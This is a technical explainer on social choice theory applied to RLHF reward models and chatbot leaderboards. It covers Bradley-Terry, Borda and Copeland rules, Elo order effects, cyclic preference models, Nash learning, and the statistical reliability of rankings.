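
A different ranking rule can avoid this problem only by accepting another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three items and two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the final ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
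- No single voter always decides the result.

Borda's rule breaks the second condition. Counting majorities pair by pair satisfies all three, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

### Does a reward model rank the majority's favourite first?

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, offers several tests of a reward model. One is Condorcet consistency. A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer in pairwise comparisons, and a rule is Condorcet consistent if it ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

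Ordinary Bradley-Terry training does not always rank the Condorcet winner first, meaning the answer that beats every other answer by majority vote. Suppose 51 labellers rank three answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both B and C by 51 to 49. But B beats C by 100 to 0, so B has the most pairwise votes overall, with a Borda total of 149 against 102 for A and 49 for C. If every pair has the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry model that fits a separate score for each answer also ranks B first.

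Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the two methods agree. At the best fit, raising or lowering an answer's score slightly does not change the loss, so the model's predicted number of wins for that answer must equal the actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same opponents. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the win totals.

Whether the failure matters depends on what the developer wants. Of the 100 labellers, 49 rank A last and none rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability. Critics object that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

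Xiao and colleagues argue that the failure rarely occurs in practice, because usually only one labeller judges each pair. If every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, each contest ends 1–0, so an answer wins as many votes as contests. Borda's and Copeland's rules then give the same order. An answer that wins all its contests comes first, and if the labels follow a ranking, the reward model reproduces it. Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why RLHF succeeds.

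However, the guarantee concerns the recorded labels, which may not match what most people prefer. In the example with 51 and 49 labellers, suppose the developer draws a new labeller at random for each pair. A wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time, B wins both of its own 49% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 25%. The reward model is therefore almost twice as likely to rank B first as A, even though A is the majority's favourite.

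A reward model also estimates vote shares from similar pairs, so it tends to recover the Borda order if it is trained on thousands of pairs like these, even with only one label per pair. Xiao and colleagues' argument covers a single prompt in isolation, where each answer's score can vary independently.

### Taking a majority label first

Xiao and colleagues propose collecting several people's votes on each pair of answers and replacing them with the majority label before training. The Bradley-Terry model then ranks answers by the number of pairwise majority votes they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the example, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if every labeller ranks all the answers, this method ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one and respects unanimous preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers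 already take majority votes, mainly to remove noise.

A drawback of the change is that a 51–49 vote and a 100–0 vote produce the same label, so the scores no longer reflect how many people agreed. In the vote table with the cycle, all three answers get the same score.

If an answer wins every comparison, raising its score always lowers the loss, so no finite score is best. The developer has to stop training early or penalise large scores, and the gap between that answer's score and the others depends on which they choose. The same problem occurs when each pair has only one label.

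### When a reward model contradicts everyone

A more basic test, called Pareto optimality, requires that if every labeller prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. A Bradley-Terry model passes this test if every pair has the same number of votes and each answer can have any score. To score new answers, real reward models have to calculate scores from features of the text, which restricts the scores they can give and can make them fail the test.

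*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Its counterexample starts with three answers that have two features each: A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). A majority of labellers value both features and rank the answers from best to worst as A, B, C. The others dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so their order is C, B, A.

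B's win total is exactly halfway between A's and C's, so the Bradley-Terry scores are evenly spaced. A linear model can produce that spacing only by giving the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight of zero.

Next, the developer adds a near-copy of each answer, which hardly affects the fit. C's copy is at (−0.01, 0.02). The majority prefer the copy to C because its features add up to slightly more, and the minority prefer it because it has less of the first feature. Everyone therefore prefers the copy, but the reward model scores it lower than C.

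Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any of a broad class of training losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. These losses also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if the pairwise majorities form a ranking the model can represent, the model reproduces it. An earlier proof of majority failures relied on comparing some pairs more often than others, but Ge and colleagues show that linear models can fail even when every pair has the same number of votes.

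A linear model trained on majority labels with a suitable loss satisfies majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only majorities can still contradict a unanimous preference. They instead propose an algorithm that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the answer with the most majority wins among those that a linear score can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This algorithm satisfies majority consistency and never contradicts a unanimous preference, provided that each labeller's own ranking follows a linear score.

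A more flexible reward model can still contradict unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their weights. In their explanation, very large score gaps increase the training loss when labellers disagree, so training uses the model's limited weights to fit the comparisons that are most frequent or involve the largest differences in features. A small difference on which everyone agrees may then have too little effect on the scores.

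Hollender and Kraiczy also show that, under some further assumptions, a linear model respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, though it can still contradict majorities. Real answers come from language models, so a developer could approach this ideal only by selecting or reweighting pairs.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured such failures on real preferences. Their method keeps every unanimous preference and drops enough majority preferences to break any cycles. It then looks for linear scores that agree with the remaining preferences, adding a separate correction to each answer's score where necessary. New answers have no correction, so the developer can score them only with the linear part. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets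 wrong. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, the linear part contradicted 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry model. This figure combines both kinds of preference, so it does not show how often a reward model contradicts a unanimous one.

Complete agreement is also rare among large groups of labellers. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the test more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. A reward model would clearly be wrong if it gave the lower score to a response that was better on every principle.

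### The assumptions and sparse data

Most of these results assume a complete table of votes, which real datasets rarely provide.

| Result | What it assumes | Where real data differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry gives the Borda order | Equal votes on every pair, and a free score for each answer | Many pairs have no votes, and answers share one network |
| One label per pair puts the recorded winner first | Exactly one label on every pair, and free scores | Many prompts have only two answers |
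| Majority labels give the Copeland order | A majority on every pair, and free scores | Many pairs have one vote or an even split |
| A linear model can contradict everyone | Fixed features | Developers usually train the features too |

Ouyang and colleagues' data fit the second row well, because one labeller ranked all the answers to a prompt and so supplied the label for every pair. In that case the theorem implies only that the model can reproduce one person's ranking. When a prompt has just two answers, no cycle can occur, and the theorem does not determine how the reward model will score a third.

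Comparisons between whole models are also sparse. The Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed covered only 15% of the possible pairs. When so many pairs are missing, a simple count of wins favours models that happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model adjusts for opponents' strength and needs only a chain of comparisons linking all the models, which is a good reason to prefer it for leaderboards.

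The adjustment assumes that score differences add up. From A's 60–40 win over B and B's 62–38 win over C, the model predicts that A beats C 71% of the time, but in the vote table A wins only 30%. Xing measured a small cyclic share, which suggests that errors this large are unusual when whole AI models are compared, but that measurement covers only the pairs with enough votes.

### Elo ratings and the order of matches

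The Elo system updates ratings after each vote, so a leaderboard can add new votes without recalculating everything. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score and new rating are:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and, in most versions, one half for a tie. K is the step size. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, rescaled so that a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1.

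Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1,400, K (the maximum rating change per vote) is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1,416 and B falls to 1,384. Because B is now rated lower, its win changes each rating by about 17.5 points, and B finishes about 3 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same margin.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that each Elo update is one step towards the best Bradley-Terry fit, based on a single vote. With a fixed step size, the ratings never settle because each new vote moves them again. For two equally good models and a K of 32, the gap between their ratings has a standard deviation of roughly 75 points. A model that wins 55% of its matches against another should lead by only 35 points, so with this much variation it would be behind about a third of the time.

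A cycle makes the order of the votes matter more. If the 100 votes on A and B in the vote table come last, A usually finishes above B, with an average lead near 70 points. A Bradley-Terry fit to all 300 votes instead puts B 28 points above A.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how match order affects Elo ratings by simulating 1,000 matches between two models and shuffling the results. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When it won close to 50%, ratings from a single order often put the wrong model first, especially with a large K. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders made them much more stable.

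A small K reduces the fluctuations but makes ratings slower to reach the right level. In one of Boubdir and colleagues' tests, A was slightly better than B, and B was much better than C. With a K of 1, B's average rating over 100 orderings of the comparisons was 20 points above A's. With a K of 16, A's was higher, so the ratings with a K of 1 probably hadn't settled.

Chess players improve and decline, which is a reason to give recent games more influence. A finished language model doesn't change, so a leaderboard has little reason to favour its latest votes. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, which gives the same scores whatever order the votes came in. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) shows, however, that Elo learns the true scores at a rate competitive with the best methods if the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

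The full am-ELO method also estimates an ability for each labeller and multiplies the score gap in the formula by it. As with RGPO, "ability" here means agreement with the overall ranking. A labeller with an ability near zero chooses almost at random, and one with a negative ability tends to prefer the lower-ranked model. In simulations with disruptive labellers, the method's scores were 30% as inconsistent as those of ordinary Elo.

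### A ranking model with ties

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) develops a more detailed model for Chatbot Arena. Its data contained 1,374,996 votes on 129 chatbots, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. The votes covered 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, or 42%.

The standard Rao-Kupper and Davidson models use one number to set how common ties are across all pairs. Ameli and colleagues found that both models made errors of more than 10% on ties. Two chatbots with similar scores may tie often if they give similar answers and rarely if their styles differ, but a single number can't account for this difference.

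Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own tie threshold. Estimating thousands of thresholds separately could fit chance variation, so they calculated each one from a smaller set of numbers belonging to the two chatbots. This reduced the errors on ties about a hundredfold and also improved the fit to wins and losses. The version used for their main ranking has 20 of these numbers per chatbot, or 2,580 in total, for 3,455 pairs. With that many numbers, a close fit to the observed tie rates is unsurprising, but they also report better predictions.

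A second extension lets the uncertainty of a comparison vary from pair to pair. Each chatbot has an average score, and its performance varies around that average. If two chatbots do well and badly on the same requests, the difference between their scores varies little, so the one with a slightly higher average wins most votes. The model divides the gap in average scores by the standard deviation of this difference before calculating the chance of a win.

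This allows some patterns that the Bradley-Terry model rules out, because the log-odds around a loop no longer have to add up to zero. Majority cycles are still impossible because the chatbot with the higher average score is always more likely to win.

Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of their model, which differed in how they treated ties and differences in uncertainty between pairs of chatbots. In the 12 versions whose rankings they examined in detail, the top chatbots kept nearly the same places, while lower-ranked chatbots moved more. Allowing the uncertainty to differ between pairs changed the rankings more than the treatment of ties did, even though better tie models greatly improved the fit. However, all 30 versions rank the chatbots by a single average score, so they would agree on the top places even if the votes there contained a cycle.

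## Training without assuming a ranking

A developer who does not want to force a cycle into a ranking can train a model that takes in two answers at once and predicts which one people will prefer. Such a model does not score each answer separately, so it can predict that people will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that most theoretical work still uses formulas that rule out cycles, often because they simplify the mathematics.

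### Models that can represent a cycle

The most direct method is to show a language model the prompt and both answers and train it to predict which one people prefer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting with a language model prompted to choose the better answer, then training it on human labels. However, the prediction can change when the two answers swap places. The method also takes more computation, because comparing 64 answers with one another requires the model to process 2,016 pairs, while a reward model processes each answer once.

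The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* avoids both problems. It processes each answer separately and gives it a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a score. With two numbers per answer, the prediction is:

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the answers only reverses the sign, so their order doesn't affect which one is preferred. If every answer's second number is 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, the score difference used in the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise the vectors can point in any direction, and each answer beats those that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it.

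Three vectors at evenly spaced angles can therefore reproduce the cyclic vote table, in which A beats B 60–40, B beats C 62–38 and C beats A 70–30. For example, A can be (0.90, 0), B (−0.26, 0.45) and C (−0.54, −0.94). For A over B, the formula gives 0.90 × 0.45 − 0 × (−0.26) = 0.41, which corresponds to 60%. The same calculation gives 62% for B over C and 70% for C over A. With enough numbers per answer, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

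Two numbers are not enough if a fourth answer beats all three. A, B and C surround the circle, and no answer can beat more than half of it. Longer vectors can solve this case, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that, for vectors of any fixed length, some cycles leave no room for an overall winner. Its hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score:

log-odds of A over B = (r_A − r_B) + cyclic part

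The hybrid adds the difference in scores to a cyclic part, which uses the vector formula. An option can be the overall winner if its score is high enough. For the vote table, the scores can put B ahead of A by 0.18 while the cyclic part favours A by 0.58. The sum favours A by 0.40, which gives a 60% probability that A is preferred to B. The hybrid keeps the cyclic part of the votes, which a Bradley-Terry fit discards.

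In practice, the two parts overlap. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if its vectors average to zero, but in one trained model the vectors, each of length 1, averaged (0.13, −0.51). The researchers acknowledge that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ranking.

### A mixture that no rival beats

Reinforcement learning normally makes the highest-scoring answers more likely. When preferences form a cycle, no answer is best, so training needs another aim. Munos and colleagues propose a language model whose answers people prefer to any rival model's at least half the time on average. If two competing players both use such a model, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that games of this kind always have an equilibrium if the players may choose at random.

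For the vote table, the equilibrium follows from each majority's margin: 0.10 for A over B, 0.12 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities with which the model gives each answer. Its gains and losses must balance against each possible rival:

- Against a rival that always gives A: 0.20 × p_C = 0.10 × p_B
- Against a rival that always gives B: 0.10 × p_A = 0.12 × p_C
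- Against a rival that always gives C: 0.12 × p_B = 0.20 × p_A

B must therefore be twice as likely as C, and A must be 1.2 times as likely as C. The probabilities are 28.6% for A, 47.6% for B and 23.8% for C. The table shows a check of this result, which multiplies each probability by that answer's share of votes against the rival.

| Rival's answer | From A | From B | From C | Mixture's win rate |
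|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.286 × 0.50 | 0.476 × 0.40 | 0.238 × 0.70 | 50% |
| B | 0.286 × 0.60 | 0.476 × 0.50 | 0.238 × 0.38 | 50% |
| C | 0.286 × 0.30 | 0.476 × 0.62 | 0.238 × 0.50 | 50% |

A rival that mixes answers also gets 50%, because its result is an average of these rows. The safest policy that doesn't randomise is to give B every time, which loses 60–40 to A. The mixture therefore raises the worst result from 40% to 50%.

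An answer's probability can fall when it wins by more. If C beat A by 99 to 1, C's probability would fall to 14% and B's would rise to 69%, because C would be a stronger choice for a rival and B beats C. Near-copies do less harm than under Borda's rule, where a paraphrase of B moved C from first place to last. Here the two versions of B share its 47.6%, and A and C keep their probabilities.

If one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no vote is evenly split, the equilibrium mixes answers only if there is no such winner. In the earlier example where 51 labellers rank A first and 49 rank it last, the model always gives A, so Nash learning doesn't always protect minority tastes.

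Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse tastes better when three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group can then change which answer the reward model scores highest, while the equilibrium barely moves. But the trained model switches completely only if training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the Bradley-Terry scores then also produces a mixture of 6% A, 29% B and 65% C. Unlike the equilibrium, this mixture would lose 57% of the time to a model that always gives B.

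In practice, Nash learning also includes a drift penalty. The penalty ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players favour better options but don't always choose them. The penalty also weakens the guarantee. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and the same starting model, the probabilities become about 25% for A, 40% for B and 35% for C, and a rival that always gives B wins about 52% of the time.

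### Self-play

A developer could look for the equilibrium by training two language models against each other, but this is often unstable and requires memory for both. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one model is enough, because both players face the same game. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model generates several answers to a prompt.
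2. A preference model compares every pair of them.
3. Each answer receives its share of wins as a reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

When preferences form a cycle, this process may never settle. If the model mostly gives B, A earns the highest reward. Once A becomes common, C does best, and once C becomes common, B does. Swamy and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for the average of all versions produced during training, not for the last one.

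Storing many versions of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model's answers with those of a blend of its current and starting versions. They prove that the latest version then approaches the penalised equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

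Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on simulated control tasks with artificial preferences. When they created cycles by pooling the preferences of subgroups, self-play consistently found the mixture, while training with a reward model always produced one fixed behaviour. Self-play also needed fewer samples than reward-model training when a single score determined the preferences, so this advantage did not depend on cycles.

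Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text and used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. Their best Nash version won 59.8% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF, while plain self-play won only 48.9%. They caution that the experiment does not show Nash learning is superior, partly because the two approaches learned from different models of preference.

### Do the gains come from cycles?

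On the four cyclic test sets in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the general preference model predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got 50.0% to 62.9% right. The Bradley-Terry model's low accuracy was inevitable because a single score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. The researchers built the cycles by switching the criterion from pair to pair, and they tested the models on other pairs from the dataset used for training. The result shows that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not that people's preferences contain them.

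The hybrid model's main test was RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table gives the average accuracy of the best model of each type, all trained on the same data.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

On the smaller language model, the hybrid scored 1.23 percentage points higher than the general preference model and 1.70 higher than Bradley-Terry. But the benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), was designed to test correctness. In five of its six areas, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones. A model that gives each response a single score could get all of these right, so the gain can't be evidence of cycles in human preferences. The hybrid's largest gain over the best general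 preference model was in factual accuracy, where it scored 47.6% compared with 43.2%.

The sixth area, Ties, has prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It has only 102 prompts, and on Llama the hybrid got 76 right, one more than each of the other two types. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* nevertheless presents the hybrid's results on Ties as evidence that it handles complex preferences well.

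A more flexible model is a simpler explanation for the gains over Bradley-Terry. The best hybrids produce three numbers per answer instead of one and adjust their cyclic part to each prompt. Flexibility is a poor explanation for the gain over the general preference model on Gemma, because that model also adjusts to each prompt and its best version used four numbers per answer. The hybrid adds an ordinary score to that model, and such a score can represent only a ranking. Small design choices also matter. Letting the vectors vary in length raised a larger version of the hybrid on Llama from 70.67% to 71.25%. Malik and colleagues list another reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B that scored 84.1%, so other training choices can matter far more than a cyclic part.

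On the first RewardBench, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reported that the general preference model beat Bradley-Terry by 7.4 points on Gemma 2B. The lead shrank to 1.2 points when a different group, the hybrid's developers, retrained both models. The general preference model scored about 81%, close to the original result for vectors of the same size, while the Bradley-Terry model improved from 74.9% to 79.8%. Most of the original lead therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

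Results are also mixed for the language models trained with these systems. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a language model trained with the smaller general preference model had a win rate of 48.3%, against 44.2% for one trained with Bradley-Terry. But its answers were a fifth longer, and its length-corrected win rate was lower, at 37.7% against 42.2%.

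The hybrid did better on the corrected measure. In a separate experiment, it reached 44.8%, compared with 40.1% for Bradley-Terry. The training schedule ignored the cyclic part in the first of three rounds and gave it 42% of its normal weight in the last. With a preference model built on Llama, the same schedule reached 41.9%, while a reversed schedule, which ignored the scores in the first round, reached 38.7%. The ranking part therefore seems more useful than the cyclic part, at least early in training.

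### Costs and the case for paying them

Learning a cycle takes more data than learning a ranking. A model that scores 100 answers needs only 99 score differences to describe every preference among them, but a model with no restrictions needs a separate value for each of the 4,950 pairs. A model that allows cycles can't infer the vote on A against C from the votes on A against B and B against C, so it needs votes on that pair or on similar ones. If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, it contains no complete cycle for the model to learn from.

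Self-play adds comparisons at every training step, and its result can be awkward for users because the same request may produce A one day and C the next. In the example, someone who receives A has a 70% chance of preferring C, though no fixed choice would satisfy everyone.

These drawbacks are hard to justify if the cyclic share is as small as in Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, where it was 4.2% and noise alone would explain more than half of it. The ten-point improvement in the worst result came from a vote table that was 90% cyclic.

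Defenders of these methods can reply that votes on whole models may hide cycles among individual answers, and that a language model can produce a huge number of answers. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three labellers rank the answers at random, the chance of avoiding a majority cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. An overall winner also becomes less likely. With three labellers, the chance of having one falls by a factor of about ten when the number of answers increases a hundredfold.

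But the theorem is about whether any cycle exists, not how much cycles matter. Ten answers form 120 triples, and with three random labellers an average of 6.7 of them are cyclic. As the number of answers grows, at least one cycle becomes almost certain, but the expected share of triples that are cyclic stays at 5.6%.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to answers of unequal quality, using a model in which labellers tend to rank better answers higher. The chance that a labeller prefers one answer to another then follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The cycles appear because a fixed number of labellers judge more and more closely matched answers. If the labellers are a sample from a larger population, these cycles are noise, and a reward model with enough data would recover the right scores. The cycles reflect a real group preference only if those few labellers are the only people whose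 preferences count.

A better argument for pairwise models applies even without majority cycles. Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores can depend on which pairs the developer chooses, whereas a model that predicts each pair separately would, with unlimited data, learn the same vote shares whichever pairs were chosen. With limited data this advantage is smaller, because the model is less accurate on kinds of pairs that are rare in its training data.

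## When a ranking can be trusted

People use rankings to support three claims: that one item is better than another, that the top-ranked item is the best, and that the label on a single pair is right. Evidence that strongly supports one of these claims can support the others only weakly.

Suppose a developer compares the top-ranked item with nine other items, and each of the nine conclusions has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all nine are right is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so the item's first place is much less certain than the result of any single comparison.

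In other cases only first place is clear. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), Anand, Sankar and colleagues collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven speech synthesis systems in ten Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS came first with a score of 1,129. Eleven Labs v3 (1,056) and Sonic 3 (1,051) were so close that they shared second place.

A ranking can also be accurate when many of the labels behind it are unreliable. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt had AI judges compare answers to questions with known solutions. The judges' choices ranked the models in almost the same order as their accuracy did, with a correlation above 0.79, where 1 means the same order. But in 60% of pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the judges relied on superficial cues to choose between them. In such pairs, repetitive text could lower the chance of a given choice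 from 0.81 to 0.29. A reward model trained on these labels could learn the cues, even though they did little harm to the ranking.

### How many votes a pair needs

A developer can work out in advance how many votes it takes to tell which of two items people prefer. Lee gives the standard formula:

n = 2.63 / margin²

The constant allows a 5% chance of declaring a winner when the items are equal (the significance level) and a 90% chance of detecting a real lead (the power). With n votes, chance typically moves an item's share by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. A lead counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 90% of samples to exceed that threshold, the true margin must be 1.28 standard errors above it, or 3.24 in all. Solving margin = 3.24 × 0.5/√n for n gives the formula.

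If 56% of people prefer A, the margin is 0.06 and the developer needs 2.63/0.06², or about 731 votes. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

| Share preferring the better item | Margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, and gives the example of a 50-vote pilot in which one option gets 56%. That pilot is too small to show how many votes are needed. Its 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%, so the true margin could be zero, or large enough for 66 votes to suffice. It is safer to choose the smallest margin that matters in practice and collect enough votes to detect it.

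Close contests are common enough to matter. Lee found that six (17.6%) of the 34 model pairs on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decided votes had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 500 votes to resolve. With only 34 pairs, the true share of close contests could plausibly be from 8% to 34%.

Lee also reports margins this small in 14% of image comparisons and 41% of code comparisons. These figures are less reliable because they include pairs with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, even two equal items show a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time.

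The formula counts only votes with a winner. Counting ties as half votes shrinks the margin, as in Lee's data, and putting that smaller margin into the formula overstates the number of votes needed. In the earlier example, where A wins 60% of decided votes and 20% of all votes are ties, the developer needs 263 decided votes, or about 329 votes in all. With the half-vote margin of 0.08, the formula gives 411. This is too high because counting ties as half votes also reduces the variance, and a calculation that allows for this gives about 329 again.

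Choosing prompts more cleverly may not save many votes. Lee proves that if every kind of prompt is about equally informative, no way of dividing votes among them is much better than keeping their natural proportions. He argues that a curated benchmark can do better by using prompts that separate models more consistently. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. But MT-Bench's median margin was smaller (0.285 against 0.321), so the margins don't show a clear benefit.

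### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

If raters prefer one item to another 56% of the time, a test on 100 votes will find a significant difference only about one time in five, so the developer will usually miss a real preference.

Even a 50–50 split of 100 votes is compatible with a true share anywhere from 40% to 60%. To show that two items are practically equal, a developer has to decide which shares count as equal, then collect enough votes for the whole interval to fall inside that range. If the votes split exactly evenly, this takes 385 votes for a range of 45% to 55% and about 2,400 for a range of 48% to 52%. Any other split takes more.

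### What a bootstrap interval covers

Leaderboards usually show an interval around each score. Many calculate it with a bootstrap, which uses the collected votes as a stand-in for all the votes people might have cast. From 10,000 votes, the program draws 10,000 at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to this sample and repeats the process many times. An item's interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of its scores. Anand and colleagues used 500 repetitions.

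They then placed one system above another only if its whole interval lay higher. This rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. The two systems in second place were 5.4 points apart, with intervals of about ±2 and ±3. If their errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points, so the lead is probably real. On the usual Elo scale, though, a lead of that size means winning only 50.8% of contests. It is more direct to calculate the difference between the two scores in each repetition and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

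A bootstrap measures only how much a ranking would vary with a different random sample of votes. If all labellers favour long answers, every resample will have the same bias. In May 2026, the *Leaderboard Changelog* from Arena (formerly LMArena), which runs Chatbot Arena, reported two such biases in votes from a new source, ordinary chats that the site had turned into contests between models. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit, but this method can correct only biases that someone has noticed.

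Even a little shared error between votes limits how much collecting more of them can help. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, then n votes carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.001, the limit is 1,000. Detecting a 55% share with 90% power takes about 1,050 independent votes, so the developer could never reach that power, however many votes it collected. Lee looked for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found almost none. But more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so the check had little data, and it could not detect a bias common to all voters.

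The interval also assumes that the mix of pairs and the Bradley-Terry model are appropriate. In the earlier vote table with a cycle, 62% of people prefer B to C, but the fitted scores put C slightly ahead. With 10,000 votes per pair, nearly every resample would also put C ahead, and the intervals would make that order look almost certain.

A ranking can also depend on the mix of prompts. Anand and colleagues found that Eleven Labs v3 led a system called Bulbul v3 Beta by 47 points on text with numbers and formulas written out in words. On text that kept the numerals and symbols, Bulbul led by 4 points, a difference within the margin of error. An overall interval of ±2 or ±3 points doesn't show that the order depends on the kind of text.

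### Removing a few votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes someone would have to remove to change a leaderboard. Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the paper's program estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the scores to confirm that the order has changed.

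Removing two of the 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena was enough to swap the two leading models, both versions of GPT-4. The table also shows how many removals changed the top group, the models that no other model clearly beats according to the bootstrap intervals.

| Source of the human votes | Removals that changed the leader | Removals that changed the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
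| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

The result for the two GPT-4 models mainly shows that they were level. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77% of trials. Removing 1% at random typically moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so a reversal in 23% of trials implies a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors, which is too small to be evidence that one model was better. On the other leaderboards, the leader stayed first in every random trial, so the leads were larger, though carefully chosen removals could still overturn them.

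Percentages make large datasets look more fragile than small ones. With n votes on one pair, removing about 1.96√n of the winner's votes erases a lead that is just statistically significant. That is 62 of 1,000 votes (6%), but 1,960 of a million (0.2%). Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was the most robust because it used expert labellers and carefully designed questions. Its small size probably also raised its percentage, and because it compared only six models, it had fewer closely matched pairs.

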